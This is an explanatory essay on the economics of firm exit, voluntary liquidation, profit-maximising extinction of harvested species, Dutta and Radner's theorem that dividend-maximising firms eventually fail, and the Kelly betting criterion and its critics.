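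Suppose a unit costs £1 to make, setting up the capacity to make one unit a year costs £4, and leaving the market costs nothing. The discount rate is 2.5%. If the price were certain to stay where it was, a firm would enter at any price above £1.10, which covers the running cost and the interest on the set-up cost, and leave at any price below £1. If the price has no trend but fluctuates by about 10% a year, Dixit's equations give an entry price of about £1.47 and an exit price of about 77p. A firm already in the market will therefore continue while losing up to 23p on every unit, since coming back would cost another £4.

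When the price is between 77p and £1.47, active firms stay active and idle firms stay idle, so whether a firm is active at a given price depends on what happened earlier. Economists call this hysteresis. Dixit found it significant even when the costs of entering and leaving are small.

Eliasson, Gao and Song (2002), in *Exercising real options*, applied similar reasoning to the liquidation of whole companies. They treated the owners as holding a put option, which is a right to sell something at a fixed price. Here the owners can give up the business at any time in return for L. In their model, the owners should close when the present value of the company's operating profits has fallen to:

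L × 2r/(2r + σ²)

where σ measures how much that present value fluctuates in a year. At a discount rate of 5% and a σ of 20%, they should wait until the business is worth only 71% of what they could get for the assets. If σ is 40%, they should wait until it is worth 38%.

Eliasson and colleagues tested this on 19 American companies that liquidated voluntarily between 1990 and 2000. Companies whose profits had varied more had higher liquidation values relative to profits, as the model predicts. The interest rate had no detectable effect, although they count that prediction as a success too in their abstract. The test is weak because it uses annual accounting profits instead of present values. It also includes only companies that liquidated, so it cannot show whether similar companies with steadier profits closed sooner.

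Uncertainty therefore makes a profit-maximiser stay open longer than the simple rule suggests. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses the theory to explain why real firms tolerate operating losses for long periods, staying open even when the price is well below their average variable cost, the running cost of each unit. But managers who wanted to keep their jobs would also stay open through such losses, so staying open at a loss does not by itself show whether a firm is run for profit or for survival. A firm run for profit will, however, close if the price falls far enough.

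### What happened when solvent companies closed

Share prices offer a rough test of whether closing a solvent company pays. If investors think a company will be worth more closed than open, its shares should rise when it announces a liquidation. Researchers usually measure the abnormal return, which is the rise beyond what market-wide movements would explain.

The shares did rise in the American studies. *The Effect of Voluntary Corporate Liquidation on Shareholder Wealth* (Skantz and Marchesini, 1987) examined 37 firms that chose to liquidate between 1970 and 1982, and found that their share prices rose on the announcement by amounts that were statistically significant and large enough to matter to investors. In *The market for interfirm asset sales* (Hite, Owers and Rogers, 1987), proposals to liquidate a whole company brought an average abnormal return of 12.24%, compared with 1.66% for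 companies that succeeded in selling only part of their assets. In the worked example, owners who closed a firm worth 225 to receive 250 would gain about 11%.

In *Stock Market Response to Voluntary Liquidations and Reorganizations of Real Estate Corporations*, Elayan and Maris (1991) found that the shares of property companies rose when they announced a liquidation and fell when they announced a reorganisation, which would let the company continue. This suggests that investors saw more value in closing than in continuing, but shares may also have fallen because investors took a reorganisation as a sign that the company was in worse trouble than they had thought.

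A liquidation could raise the share price only because it reveals that the assets were worth more than investors had realised. Hite and colleagues rejected this explanation and concluded that the assets were moving to more valuable uses. Some of their evidence comes from partial sales that fell through. The sellers' shares gained 1.41% when the bid became public, but lost that gain when the offer ended. If the bid had only revealed hidden value, the shares should have kept their gain. These were sales of only part of a company, though, so the much larger gains from full liquidations might have another cause.

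Fleming and Moon (1995), in *Preserving firm value through exit*, found that companies that liquidated got little out of their assets, had low market values relative to book value, and were highly liquid. Many sold their assets to firms in the same industry, and their shareholders gained more from these sales than from sales to buyers outside it.

Sales of assets between firms in the same industry tended to happen in industries that were doing well, when their performance was at its peak. Under the exit rule, a firm weighs what it earns against what its assets would fetch, and successful rivals are likely to bid the most for machinery and sites when business is good. A mediocre firm may therefore have a stronger reason to close when its industry is booming than in a slump.

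Erwin and McConnell (1997), in *To live or let die?*, examined American companies that liquidated piecemeal, selling their assets in separate lots, between 1970 and 1991. Erwin's doctoral dissertation, *Live or let die?*, which McConnell supervised, describes in detail 61 voluntary liquidations completed between 1976 and 1991. These companies had a low Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, for their industries. Many had already tried to transfer their assets to more valuable uses.

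However, they were as profitable as their peers and no deeper in debt. This fits an exit rule in which a high liquidation value can justify closing a firm with ordinary profits. Erwin also found them no more liquid than their peers, which is hard to reconcile with Fleming and Moon's result unless the two used different measures or comparison groups. Shareholders gained most where the assets had been most underused, and those who waited for the final distributions earned more than market benchmarks over the same period.

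Company insiders seem to have expected such gains from voluntary liquidation. Eyssell (1991), in *Corporate Insiders and the Death of the Firm*, found that insiders were heavy net buyers of their companies' shares before voluntary liquidations and heavy sellers before bankruptcies. Some may also have bought shares for the votes, to help push the liquidation through.

The size of the price rises is some evidence against the idea that these companies had been maximising profit all along. Profit-maximising managers would close a company as soon as closing was worth as much as carrying on. If investors expected this, the share price would already reflect it and would hardly move on the announcement. A jump of 12% suggests either that investors had expected the managers to carry on for longer than was profitable, or that they learned something new from the announcement, such as an unusually good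 offer for the assets. Mehran, Nogler and Schwartz (1998), in *CEO incentive plans and corporate liquidation policy*, also found that liquidation increased shareholder value in 30 industrial firms between 1975 and 1986, and that chief executives' pay and shareholdings influenced the decision to liquidate.

All these samples are small, and most are now decades old. They also overlap in time and country, so some companies probably appear in more than one, and the studies should not count as fully independent confirmations. Tax also affected how much owners gained by closing. Eliasson and colleagues report that earlier researchers found favourable tax treatment of gains on asset sales to be a common feature of liquidated companies. Until 1986, an American company that sold its assets as part of a liquidation could largely avoid corporation tax on the gains. The owners still made money by closing,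 but some would have made less, or nothing, under later rules.

The more serious limitation is selection bias. The studies looked at companies that had decided to liquidate, which companies usually do when they expect to gain from it. Their average gain of 12% therefore doesn't show what would happen if solvent companies closed at random. Most solvent companies would probably be worth less closed than open. But the studies do show that some were worth more to their owners closed, which is why the weak claim needs its qualification.

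### Harvesting a species to extinction

The same comparison applies to assets other than firms. The mathematician Colin Clark used it to explain why a hunter might wipe out the animals that provide his income. Economists had mostly blamed overfishing on open access, since a fish that one boat leaves in the sea may be caught by another. *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) showed that extinction can be profitable even for a sole owner, who would receive the whole benefit of conserving the animals.

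If a company owns 10,000 whales, each worth £10,000 after the cost of catching it, and the population grows by 3% a year, the company can catch 300 whales a year without reducing the population, and earn £3 million. If it kills them all now, it gets £100 million, which earns £5 million a year at 5% interest. In the exit rule, π is 3, L is 100 and rL is 5 (in £ million), so the company makes more money by wiping out the species.

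Killing a whale pays its owner more when the proceeds would earn more in interest than the living whale would return through population growth. Slow-growing species are therefore the most at risk. Rising prices can protect them for a time. If whale prices were expected to rise by 3% a year, a whale left in the sea would return about 6%, including population growth, and the owner would do better to wait.

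The calculation assumes that the owner can catch and sell every whale without the price falling or the cost of hunting rising. But the last few whales in an ocean are expensive to find. If catching them costs more than they sell for, the owner stops hunting, and a species can survive even though its population grows slowly.

Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped the assumption that the net benefit from harvesting rises in proportion to the catch. They found that extinction was then the best policy only if the population was small to begin with, even when the interest rate exceeded the species' growth potential.

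In a later paper, *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, however, Cropper showed that a sole owner can make the most money by harvesting a species to extinction at any discount rate. This happens when the species cannot recover once its numbers fall below a minimum and the population is small enough at the start. So few animals are left that the future catch is worth less than the present one.

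The whales' owner can collect the £100 million because he outlives the whales, and shareholders can likewise outlive their company. Some agents have no such owner. If an agent keeps its earnings for itself, and nothing that happens after its end counts towards its goal, its liquidation value is zero. It then has a reason to survive whenever it expects to earn anything more, but it will still pay no more than V × Δλ a year to reduce the danger.

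## Why a firm that maximises dividends is certain to fail in the end

A firm's owners can often choose how likely it is to run out of money, because each pound they take out leaves one less to absorb future losses. They could make failure very unlikely by taking out little or nothing. Dutta and Radner proved that owners who maximise the present value of their payouts take out enough to make failure certain, although it may take a very long time.

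### From avoiding ruin to paying dividends

The mathematics of ruin began with insurance. Reppen, Rochet and Soner (2018), in *Optimal dividend policies with random profitability*, trace it to work by Filip Lundberg in 1903, and note that early researchers mostly tried to make an insurer's ruin as unlikely as possible. An insurer collects steady premiums and pays claims at random times. If premiums exceed claims on average, it has some chance of surviving for ever, but in these models a surviving insurer piles up money without limit. Hernández and Junca (2018), in *Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint*, point out that this unlimited build-up is unrealistic.

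In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed a different aim for an insurer, which was to maximise the expected present value of the dividends it pays before ruin. According to *Convexity and smoothness of scale functions and de Finetti's control problem* (2008), he wanted to make the study of ruin more realistic by letting shareholders take money out. His measure is now a standard way to value a company for its shareholders, as *Balancing Shareholder Value and Financial Stability under a Reduced-Form Liquidation Model* (2026) notes. Avanzi, Lau and Wong (2020), in *On the optimality of joint periodic and extraordinary dividend strategies*, describe it as a balance between profitability and safety, since larger dividends bring ruin sooner.

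Dutta and Radner applied the idea to firms in general. In the simplest version of their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate at random around a mean of m a year, with a variance of s. Earnings add to the firm's capital, y, and the owners can withdraw any part of it at any time. The firm fails the first time its capital reaches zero, and the owners receive nothing after that.

### Why the owners should pay out everything above a fixed level

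Suppose a firm earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million. It loses money in about three years out of ten. Its owners discount at 5%, and its capital is cash that earns no interest.

Let V(y) be the value of the firm to its owners when it has capital y. If they take out £1, they gain £1, but the value of the firm falls by V′(y), the value to them of the last pound of capital. They should therefore leave the money in when V′(y) is greater than 1, and take it out when V′(y) would otherwise fall below 1.

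An extra pound is worth most when the firm has almost no capital, because it may save the firm and all its future payouts. In the example, it is then worth about £8.10, compared with £3.20 when the firm has £2 million of capital and £1.60 when it has £4 million. Each further pound protects against a less likely run of losses, but still costs the owners the 5% a year they could have earned on it elsewhere. At about £8.4 million, an extra pound is worth exactly £1.

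The best policy is therefore a barrier policy, which pays nothing while capital is below this level and immediately pays out everything above it. *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) reports that a barrier is also best for insurers whose claims follow an exponential distribution, in which small claims are common and large ones rare. Hernández and Junca note that for some other distributions of claims, no barrier policy is optimal.

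The level of the barrier comes from an equation that V satisfies below it:

rV = mV′ + (s/2)V″

The left side is the yearly return that the owners require. On the right, mV′ is what average earnings add to the firm's value. The last term is negative, because losing £1 million hurts the owners more than gaining £1 million helps them. Dutta and Radner point out that this asymmetry comes entirely from the possibility of bankruptcy. Even risk-neutral owners therefore act cautiously when capital is low.

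The solution uses two numbers:

θ₁ = (−m + √(m² + 2rs))/s and θ₂ = (−m − √(m² + 2rs))/s

For a firm with a barrier at b, Lindensjö and Lindskog (2019), in *Optimal dividends and capital injection under dividend restrictions*, give the value below the barrier as:

V(y) = (e^(θ₁y) − e^(θ₂y))/(θ₁e^(θ₁b) − θ₂e^(θ₂b))

The barrier appears only in the denominator, so the level that makes the denominator smallest is best whatever the firm's capital. That level is:

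b* = ln(θ₂²/θ₁²)/(θ₁ − θ₂)

### Why the firm must then fail

A firm that follows this policy never has more than b* to absorb its losses. Whenever its capital is at the barrier, there is some chance that a run of losses will use it all up before it recovers. This chance may be small, but it does not shrink over time, because the owners withdraw the money that would have made the firm safer.

Dutta and Radner compare the firm's life to a series of cycles, each of which starts with capital at the barrier and ends when capital returns there or reaches zero. Every cycle carries the same chance of failure, so the firm will eventually fail, just as someone who keeps rolling a die will eventually roll a six. The expected time to failure is finite. Starting from the barrier, it is:

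E[T] = (s/2m²)(e^(2mb/s) − 1) − b/m

The table applies these formulas to the example at three discount rates.

| Discount rate | Barrier (£m) | Value at the barrier (£m) | Expected life from the barrier (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 8.4 | 20 | 121 |
| 1% | 15.2 | 100 | 3,990 |

More patient owners leave more capital in the firm, and its expected life rises much faster than the barrier does. The expected life is finite at any discount rate above zero, but for very patient owners the certainty of failure matters little in practice.

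At the barrier, the firm is worth m/r, the same as a guaranteed income equal to its average earnings. With r at 5%, that is £20 million. If the earnings were guaranteed, the owners could also withdraw the £8.4 million of capital at once and would have £28.4 million in total, so the risk of ruin costs them £8.4 million.

### What it would cost to survive

A firm can have a chance of lasting for ever if it pays out less than it earns. If it pays a steady w a year, and w is less than m, Dutta and Radner give its chance of never failing as:

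1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

Such a firm's capital tends to grow, so it takes larger losses to ruin it and its hazard rate falls towards zero. The next table compares four policies for the example firm, with starting capital of £8.4 million and a discount rate of 5%.

| Policy | Value to owners (£m) | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier at £8.4m | 20.0 | 0 |
| Pay £0.9m a year | 14.2 | 34% |
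| Pay £0.5m a year | 9.4 | 88% |
| Pay nothing | 0 | 98.5% |

The ranking depends on counting payouts as profit. If profit were measured by the present value of earnings, a measure Dutta and Radner rejected, paying no dividends would score £19.8 million and the barrier policy £17.5 million.

Owners could make the firm last longer by raising the barrier. A barrier at £12 million would increase the firm's expected life from 121 years to nearly 790, but reduce its value from £20 million to about £18.2 million. Profit-maximising owners would refuse that trade, so the strong claim fails even when much greater safety costs only 9% of the firm's value.

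The theorem that the firm is certain to fail applies only if its owners maximise profit exactly. Suppose the firm kept its barrier at £8.4 million for 200 years and then, if it still existed, cut its payouts to £0.5 million a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the change would cost the original owners less than £1,000 in present value, because it is so far in the future, but the firm would have better than a one-in-ten chance of never failing.

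### How much risk the firm takes

In the fuller version of Dutta and Radner's model, the owners also choose how risky the business is. They can accept more variance in exchange for higher average earnings, and can change their choice as capital rises and falls.

By the survival formula, if a firm pays no dividends, its chance of never failing depends on the ratio of m to s. An owner who cared only about survival would therefore choose the business with the highest ratio and stay with it. Profit-maximising owners make the same choice when capital is close to zero. As capital grows, they accept more risk, and at the barrier they choose the business with the highest average earnings, whatever the variance.

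Suppose the example firm could switch at any time to a steadier line of business that earns £0.8 million a year with a variance of 2. Its ratio of mean to variance is 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the original business. With £8.4 million of capital and no payouts, the chance of eventual ruin is about one in 800 in the steadier business and one in 67 in the original. The profit-maximising owners would still use the steadier business only while capital was below about £4 million. They would lower the barrier from £8.4 million to about £7.6 million, because they could switch to the safer business if capital ran low.

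Profit-maximising owners therefore protect the firm most carefully when it is in the greatest danger, as we would expect from the weak claim. But once the firm has a comfortable reserve, they take risks that an owner who cared only about the firm's survival would avoid.

### Safe assets, returns on capital and limits on payouts

Dutta and Radner assume that the firm has no riskless way to operate. If there were one that earned something, the firm could switch to it whenever its capital ran low and never fail. Reppen and colleagues similarly assume that the firm can never fully escape the risks of its business.

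An insurer may come close to avoiding ruin through reinsurance, which passes some of its claims to another company. If it could pass on any share of its business at a fair price, it could keep less risk as its capital fell, so its losses would shrink too. *Optimization of dividend and reinsurance strategies under ruin probability constraint* (Liang and Yao, 2010) rules this out by assuming that the insurer must keep at least a minimum share of each claim. The paper then shows that the insurer's chance of ruin within any fixed period is above zero.

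The theorem also requires decreasing returns, in the sense that an extra pound of capital must add less to average yearly earnings than the owners could earn on it elsewhere. In the example, an extra pound adds nothing, because the firm's cash earns no interest. Radner (1996), in *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale*, explains that with constant or increasing returns, the maximum profit would be either infinite or zero.

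This assumption is questionable, because real firms can put their reserves in bonds or a bank account. But if the firm earned the full 5% on its cash, leaving a pound inside would cost the owners nothing and make the firm safer. The owners would always gain by delaying payouts further, so a higher barrier would always be better and there would be no best policy. For a best policy to exist, the firm's cash must earn less than the owners could get elsewhere, perhaps because of tax. If the gap is small, the barrier will be high and the firm may last for an extremely long time.

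Finally, failure is certain only if the owners can withdraw money quickly. Radner showed that if payouts are limited to less than average earnings, capital can grow beyond the barrier and the firm may survive for ever. If its owners could take only £0.9 million a year, the example firm would have at least a 34% chance of never failing, starting from £8.4 million. As the limit rises, the chance of surviving for ever falls towards zero.

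Transaction costs are less of a problem for the theorem. Avanzi and colleagues studied owners who can take regular dividends cheaply but pay a fixed fee for extra ones. If the business is profitable enough, owners let capital build up to a trigger level before paying an extra dividend. The trigger still limits capital, so the argument for certain failure applies.

### When owners can put money back

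So far the owners have only taken money out. A firm that runs out of cash may still have good prospects, so its owners might prefer to rescue it. In *Optimization of capital injections and absolutely continuous dividend payments*, Guérin, Mata and colleagues (2026) call certain ruin a well-known drawback of the classical dividend problem and study owners who can also put money in.

Løkka and Zervos showed in 2008 that a firm's owners either never rescue it or always do, and later work found the same in a more complex model. Each time capital reaches zero, the firm's prospects are the same as they were the time before, so if one rescue is worthwhile, every later one is too.

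In the example, the first pound of capital is worth about £8.10 to the owners, so they should rescue the firm unless getting £1 into it costs them more than that. The same calculation gives a limit of about £2.50 for owners who discount at 20% and £45 for those who discount at 1%. Raising money usually costs far less than any of these limits. If it cost £1.10 to get £1 into the firm, Lindensjö and Lindskog's formulas would give a barrier of only £2.3 million, and the firm would never fail. Its owners would keep less cash in it because they could always supply more.

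Fixed costs, such as legal fees, can also determine whether rescuing a firm is worthwhile. The example firm is worth £20 million when it holds £8.4 million of capital, so its owners would pay up to £11.6 million in fixed costs to restore it to that level. *Band Control of Mutual Proportional Reinsurance* (2011) finds a similar limit for an insurer that can call on its members for cash, and if fixed costs exceed that limit, the best policy is to let the insurer fail.

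In these models, owners add capital only when the firm has none left. But *Optimal Dividends and Proactive Capital Injection over a Finite Horizon* (2026) shows that raising money earlier can be worthwhile if financing may become more expensive.

Refinancing is the most serious challenge to the theorem, because in the example the owners would rescue the firm unless refinancing were extremely expensive. Dutta and Radner recognised that a firm with moderate refinancing costs could survive indefinitely through repeated rescues. But they argued that each rescue might cost more than the last, and that under suitable conditions the owners would eventually stop rescuing the firm.

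They also suggested that shareholders who cannot observe an entrepreneur's ability or effort may let the entrepreneur go after large enough losses. This seems a more convincing reason for rescues to stop. In the simple model, everyone knows that the firm will still earn £1 million a year on average after it has lost all its money, but real investors would wonder whether its prospects were ever that good.

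Reppen and colleagues allow those prospects to change. In their model, a firm's average earnings move at random but tend to return to a normal level. If the outlook is poor enough, the owners should close the firm at once and take its cash, however much it has. If the outlook is bad but not hopeless, they should keep the firm running only while it has enough cash to wait for a recovery. If cash runs low before earnings improve, they should close the firm while it still has some left to distribute.

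### What the owners receive at the end

The simple model also assumes that a failed firm is worth nothing. Dutta and Radner show that a positive scrap value does not prevent failure, because the best policy is still a barrier. The scrap value in fact shortens the firm's life. If the example firm's owners received £10 million at failure, they would lower the barrier from £8.4 million to £6.5 million, and the firm's expected life would fall from 121 years to about 43. If they received £20 million, the barrier would be zero and they would close the firm immediately. This agrees with the exit rule, since £20 million earns £1 million a year at a discount rate of 5%.

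A penalty has the opposite effect. Mastromonaco, Fendri and colleagues (2026) prove in *A new perspective on the Løkka-Zervos dichotomy for absolutely continuous dividend strategies* that increasing the cost owners must pay at ruin raises the barrier. If failure cost the example firm's owners £10 million, they would raise the barrier to £9.3 million, and the firm's expected life would be about 200 years, but it would still eventually fail. Mastromonaco and colleagues also find cases in which the owners should never add capital, however cheap it is, and should liquidate as fast as they can.

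Takeovers mainly threaten managers who keep too much money in the firm. Dutta and Radner point out that an entrepreneur who accumulates more assets than is profitable may attract a takeover bid. They expect this threat to limit hoarding but not necessarily end it, because a takeover is expensive and may drive away people whose knowledge the firm needs.

### Requiring the firm to last longer

Customers need an insurer to survive long enough to pay their claims, so a regulator may not accept the barrier that owners prefer. Several models add a safety requirement and calculate how much it reduces profit.

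Liang and Yao limit the probability that an insurer fails within a set period. If the profit-maximising barrier already meets the limit, the insurer keeps it. Otherwise the insurer must use a higher barrier, at which the probability of failure equals the limit, and the insurer's value to shareholders falls. The requirement delays failure but does not prevent it, because the barrier still caps the insurer's capital.

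Hernández and Junca instead set a minimum for the insurer's expected lifetime, with later years discounted just as later dividends are. Under a 20-year requirement, the insurer's average discounted lifetime must be at least as long as that of a company certain to last exactly 20 years.

In their numerical example, an insurer receives premiums of 1.3 a year and faces one claim a year on average, with an average size of 1. The owners discount at 10%. The formulas give a profit-maximising barrier of about 0.8, so if the insurer starts with capital of 5, the owners immediately withdraw 4.2. The insurer's discounted lifetime is then equivalent to about two years. To meet a 20-year requirement, it would have to raise the barrier to about 7.9, and its value to the owners would fall from 6.2 to 2.5.

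If its starting capital is below about 4.2, the insurer cannot meet the 20-year requirement even if it never pays a dividend. At exactly that level, it could comply only by never paying one, which would make it worth nothing to its owners.

Lindensjö and Lindskog consider a rule that forbids dividends while capital is below a set level. If owners cannot add money, the rule raises the barrier whenever the set level is above the barrier they would have chosen. But if they can add money cheaply, a strict enough rule can make them stop rescuing the firm, because they would have to put in money whenever it ran out but might wait a very long time to get any back.

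In the example with refinancing at £1.10 per pound, this would happen only if the regulator banned dividends by firms holding less than about £54 million. A firm that reached that level would be extremely safe, but one that started with £2 million would have about a 37% chance of failing before it got there, even though its owners would have saved it without the rule.

*Stochastic Control of Dividends with a Drawdown Penalty* (2025) penalises the company when its capital is too far below its previous peak, partly because policies that always lead to ruin could cause trouble with the supervisor. The best policy then switches between paying no dividends and paying them at the maximum rate.

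### Failure after too long in distress

Many firms fail before their capital reaches zero, because regulators step in or customers and lenders lose confidence. *Outrunning the Omega Clock* (Bodnariu, Engler and Rodosthenous, 2026) models this with a distress threshold. While capital is below the threshold, the firm faces an additional hazard rate of failure, q, and it still fails at once if capital reaches zero. The more total time it spends in distress, the more likely it is to have failed, even if it recovers in between.

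A hazard rate works like an addition to the discount rate, so the owners in effect discount at r + q during distress and at r the rest of the time. If the threshold is very high, the firm is effectively always in distress. With q at 15%, owners who discount at 5% would then behave as if they discounted at 20%. The example firm's barrier would fall from £8.4 million to £3.6 million, so the owners would take their money out sooner.

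If the threshold is low, there is again a single barrier, but the owners may delay payouts to keep the firm out of distress. This differs from the classical model, where a higher discount rate always brings payouts forward.

For thresholds in between, Bodnariu and colleagues find two separate ranges of capital in which the owners should take money out. A healthy firm pays dividends only when its capital is above a high barrier. If losses push the firm far enough into distress, the owners withdraw a lump sum and run it with a much smaller reserve from then on, because it has become too unlikely to recover before it fails.

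*Optimal Dividends and Voluntary Liquidation under Omega-Type Regulatory Termination* (2026) also models a firm that faces this kind of danger, but whose owners can choose to liquidate it. The paper identifies conditions under which they should never do so. Even under those conditions, the owners follow a barrier policy.

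## Repeated gambles: expected wealth against the risk of ruin

An investor who leaves everything invested until a fixed date, and maximises expected wealth at that date, can be far more reckless than Dutta and Radner's owners, even though the investor ends up with nothing if the money runs out first. Owners who have drawn dividends for years keep that money when their firm fails.

### Staking everything on a favourable coin

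Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, and a gambler can bet any part of her money on heads at even odds. She starts with £1, plays ten rounds, and cares only about how much she has at the end.

Each pound she bets becomes 0.6 × £2 = £1.20 on average, while a pound she holds back stays a pound. She should therefore bet everything in the last round, which makes each pound she brings into it worth £1.20 to her, however many she has. The ninth round offers the same choice with larger sums, so she should bet everything in that round too, and so on back to the first. Her expected final wealth is 1.2¹⁰ pounds, or about £6.19.

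That average comes entirely from the 0.6¹⁰ (about 0.6%) chance that she wins ten times in a row, turning her £1 into £1,024. Otherwise she ends with nothing. After 100 rounds, her expected wealth would be about £83 million, but her chance of having any money left would be less than one in ten billion trillion.

Unlike the earnings of Dutta and Radner's firm, the gambler's future winnings are proportional to her money, so her last pound is worth no more to her than any other.

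If she held back 1% of her money each round, she could never lose all of it, assuming money can be divided without limit. Her expected wealth after ten rounds would fall by less than 2%, to £6.09, but she would still refuse because she maximises expected wealth. This kind of survival isn't worth much, though, since a single loss would wipe out 99% of her money.

### The Kelly stake

Kelly's gambler maximises the growth rate of wealth instead. If he bets a fraction f of his money each round, a win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run he wins about 60% of the time, so the growth rate per round, in natural logarithms, is:

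g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest where its derivative is zero, which happens when:

0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f)

The solution is f = 0.2, so he should bet 20% of his money each round. His wealth then grows by about 2% a round. For a bet that wins with probability p and pays a profit of b pounds for each pound staked, the same steps give f = p − (1 − p)/b.

The table shows what would happen to £1 over 100 rounds at different stakes. A gambler is as likely to finish above the median as below it.

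| Stake each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £7.24 | £4.50 |
| 20% | £50.50 | £7.49 |
| 40% | £2,200 | £0.78 |
| 100% | £83 million | £0 |

At stakes above about 39%, the growth rate is negative, although expected wealth still rises. Betting too little does much less harm, since half the Kelly stake still gives about three-quarters of the maximum growth rate.

### Whether almost certain ruin can be rational

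Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, publicly defended betting more than the Kelly stake. He planned to give his money away, and argued that a donor's second billion does as much good as the first because the world's problems are so large. In one of his examples, someone with $100,000 has a one-in-ten chance of winning 10,000 times their stake. Kelly's formula gives a stake of about $10,000, but he said he would bet more like $50,000.

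Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, disputes his premise because a sensible donor funds the best projects first, so the second billion does less good. She also objects to the betting strategy. Someone who keeps betting everything is virtually certain to go broke, and she finds it absurd to accept this for the sake of a winning streak whose probability shrinks towards zero. She argues that the Kelly rule requires no particular attitude to risk because it follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent results approaches its expected value.

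This derivation proves less than she suggests. As one of Constantin's readers pointed out, the law applies to the average growth per round, and the total does not converge in the same way. Over 100 rounds, the number of heads typically differs from 60 by about five, and each extra head in place of a tail multiplies a Kelly gambler's final wealth by 1.5. Constantin also attributes the all-in strategy's high expected wealth to outcomes with zero probability, but such outcomes add nothing to an average. After any finite number of rounds, an unbroken winning streak has a small but positive probability, and its prize is large enough to keep the expected wealth high.

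Demski (2021) disagrees in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, arguing that repetition alone gives no reason for caution, because betting everything maximises expected money over one round or a thousand. People who reject this strategy do so because they don't value money linearly. If they value each doubling of their wealth equally, their utility is the logarithm of money. The formula for g(f) then gives their expected gain in utility from one round, so they should bet the Kelly stake even if they play only once.

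People often defend the Kelly rule because, in the long run, it leads to the highest wealth at the median and at any other fixed percentile. Demski considers maximising the median a poor general principle for decisions, since it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Demski still recommends the Kelly stake as a rule of thumb, because people seem to value money roughly logarithmically.

Demski accepts one argument for Kelly betting that doesn't depend on logarithmic utility, that any other strategy can beat it at most half the time. This could matter to people who want to be richer than their rivals. The claim is not quite true as stated, because a rival who copies the Kelly stakes until the final round and then bets 21% will finish slightly ahead 60% of the time. The exact result is that no strategy has more than a one-in-c chance of ending with c times the Kelly gambler's wealth.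 Someone who bets everything on heads for ten rounds reaches this limit. They have a one-in-165 chance of seeing ten heads, which would leave them with 165 times the Kelly gambler's wealth.

Samuelson had objected to the Kelly rule decades earlier. He agreed that over enough rounds a Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up richer than someone who bets a different fixed fraction, but he did not accept that everyone should therefore follow the rule. Suppose a gambler values money by its square root, so that four times as much money is worth twice as much to her. Her best stake on the 60% coin is about 38% of her wealth, however many rounds she plays. Her wealth will typically grow by only 0.1% a round, but by her own measure the rare large fortunes more than make up for this. Samuelson repeated the point in a 1979 paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable, *Why we should not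 make mean log of wealth big though years to act are long*.

The economist Jan Mossin showed that people whose utility is a power of their wealth, such as its square root, can treat every bet as if it were their last. More rounds therefore bring them no closer to the Kelly stake. Before coming across this result, Demski believed that a long series of bets would push most people towards Kelly's rule, whatever they wanted in the end.

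The physicist Ole Peters and others who work on what they call ergodicity economics reject the idea that the stake should depend on a personal taste for risk. They argue that a gambler should maximise growth over time because she lives through only one sequence of bets. The right measure of growth depends on how her wealth changes. If gains and losses are proportional to her wealth, she should measure growth by the logarithm of wealth and bet the Kelly stake. If each round adds or subtracts a sum that doesn't depend on her wealth, she should maximise the expected gain. On this view, the use of the logarithm follows from how the gamble changes her wealth and requires no assumption about her preferences.

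Demski finds this answer ad hoc. Peters averages the growth from one round to the next because winnings, which grow with the gambler's wealth, have no stable average over time. Demski suspects that choosing this quantity amounts to assuming logarithmic utility without saying so. The method also requires treating a decision that might come up once in a lifetime as one round of an endless game.

Demski's criticism seems right on whether the all-in gambler is irrational, since she can agree with everything Peters says about growth and still prefer the strategy with an average of £83 million. But hardly anyone has such preferences over unlimited sums, and nobody could pay her if she kept winning. If she started with £1, fifty wins in a row would entitle her to more than £1,000 trillion, which exceeds all the wealth in the world.

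### A ceiling on winnings

A limit on what the gambler can win makes her much more careful, even if she values every pound equally. Suppose she has £100 and can leave with at most £200. If she bets the full £100 at once, she has a 60% chance of ending with £200, so her expected wealth is £120.

She can do better with smaller bets if she has enough time. If she bets the same amount each round until she has either £200 or nothing, and her £100 covers n such bets, her chance of reaching £200 is:

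1/(1 + (2/3)ⁿ)

Bets of £50 give her a 69% chance, bets of £20 give 88%, and bets of £10 give 98%. She therefore expects about £197 with £10 bets, but the game lasts 48 rounds on average.

With many rounds left, even a fairly small sum will almost certainly grow to £200. If she were ruined, she would lose a nearly certain prize, while doubling her money early would gain her very little. Her last few pounds are now worth more to her than the next £100 would be, much as the last pound of capital was for Dutta and Radner's firm. She should make the smallest bets allowed if the number of rounds is unlimited, but should again bet the whole £100 if only one round is left.

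In a well-known version of the game, the player starts with $25, the ceiling is $250 and there are 300 rounds. A computer can find the strategy that maximises expected money by working backwards from the final round. Its opening bet is about $2, compared with a Kelly stake of $5, although many small opening bets do almost as well. This strategy earns $246.61 on average, while Kelly betting, with smaller bets near the ceiling, earns $238.04. The player who maximises expected money therefore takes less risk here than the Kelly gambler. But if she had only $25 with three rounds left, she could not reach the ceiling, so she should bet everything.

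An agent who maximises expected money therefore protects herself when she has a lot to lose by going broke and little to gain from a quick win. Even then, she accepts a small risk of ruin that an agent who cared only about survival would avoid by not betting.

### What people did with the coin

Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey offered this game to 61 people for real money and reported the results in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2016). Most players were students of economics or finance, and the rest were young professionals at investment firms. Each started with $25 and had thirty minutes to bet on a simulated coin, enough time for about 300 flips. Players were told clearly that the coin had a 60% chance of heads. They knew there was a maximum payout, but learned the amount, $250, only if they placed a bet that could take them to it.

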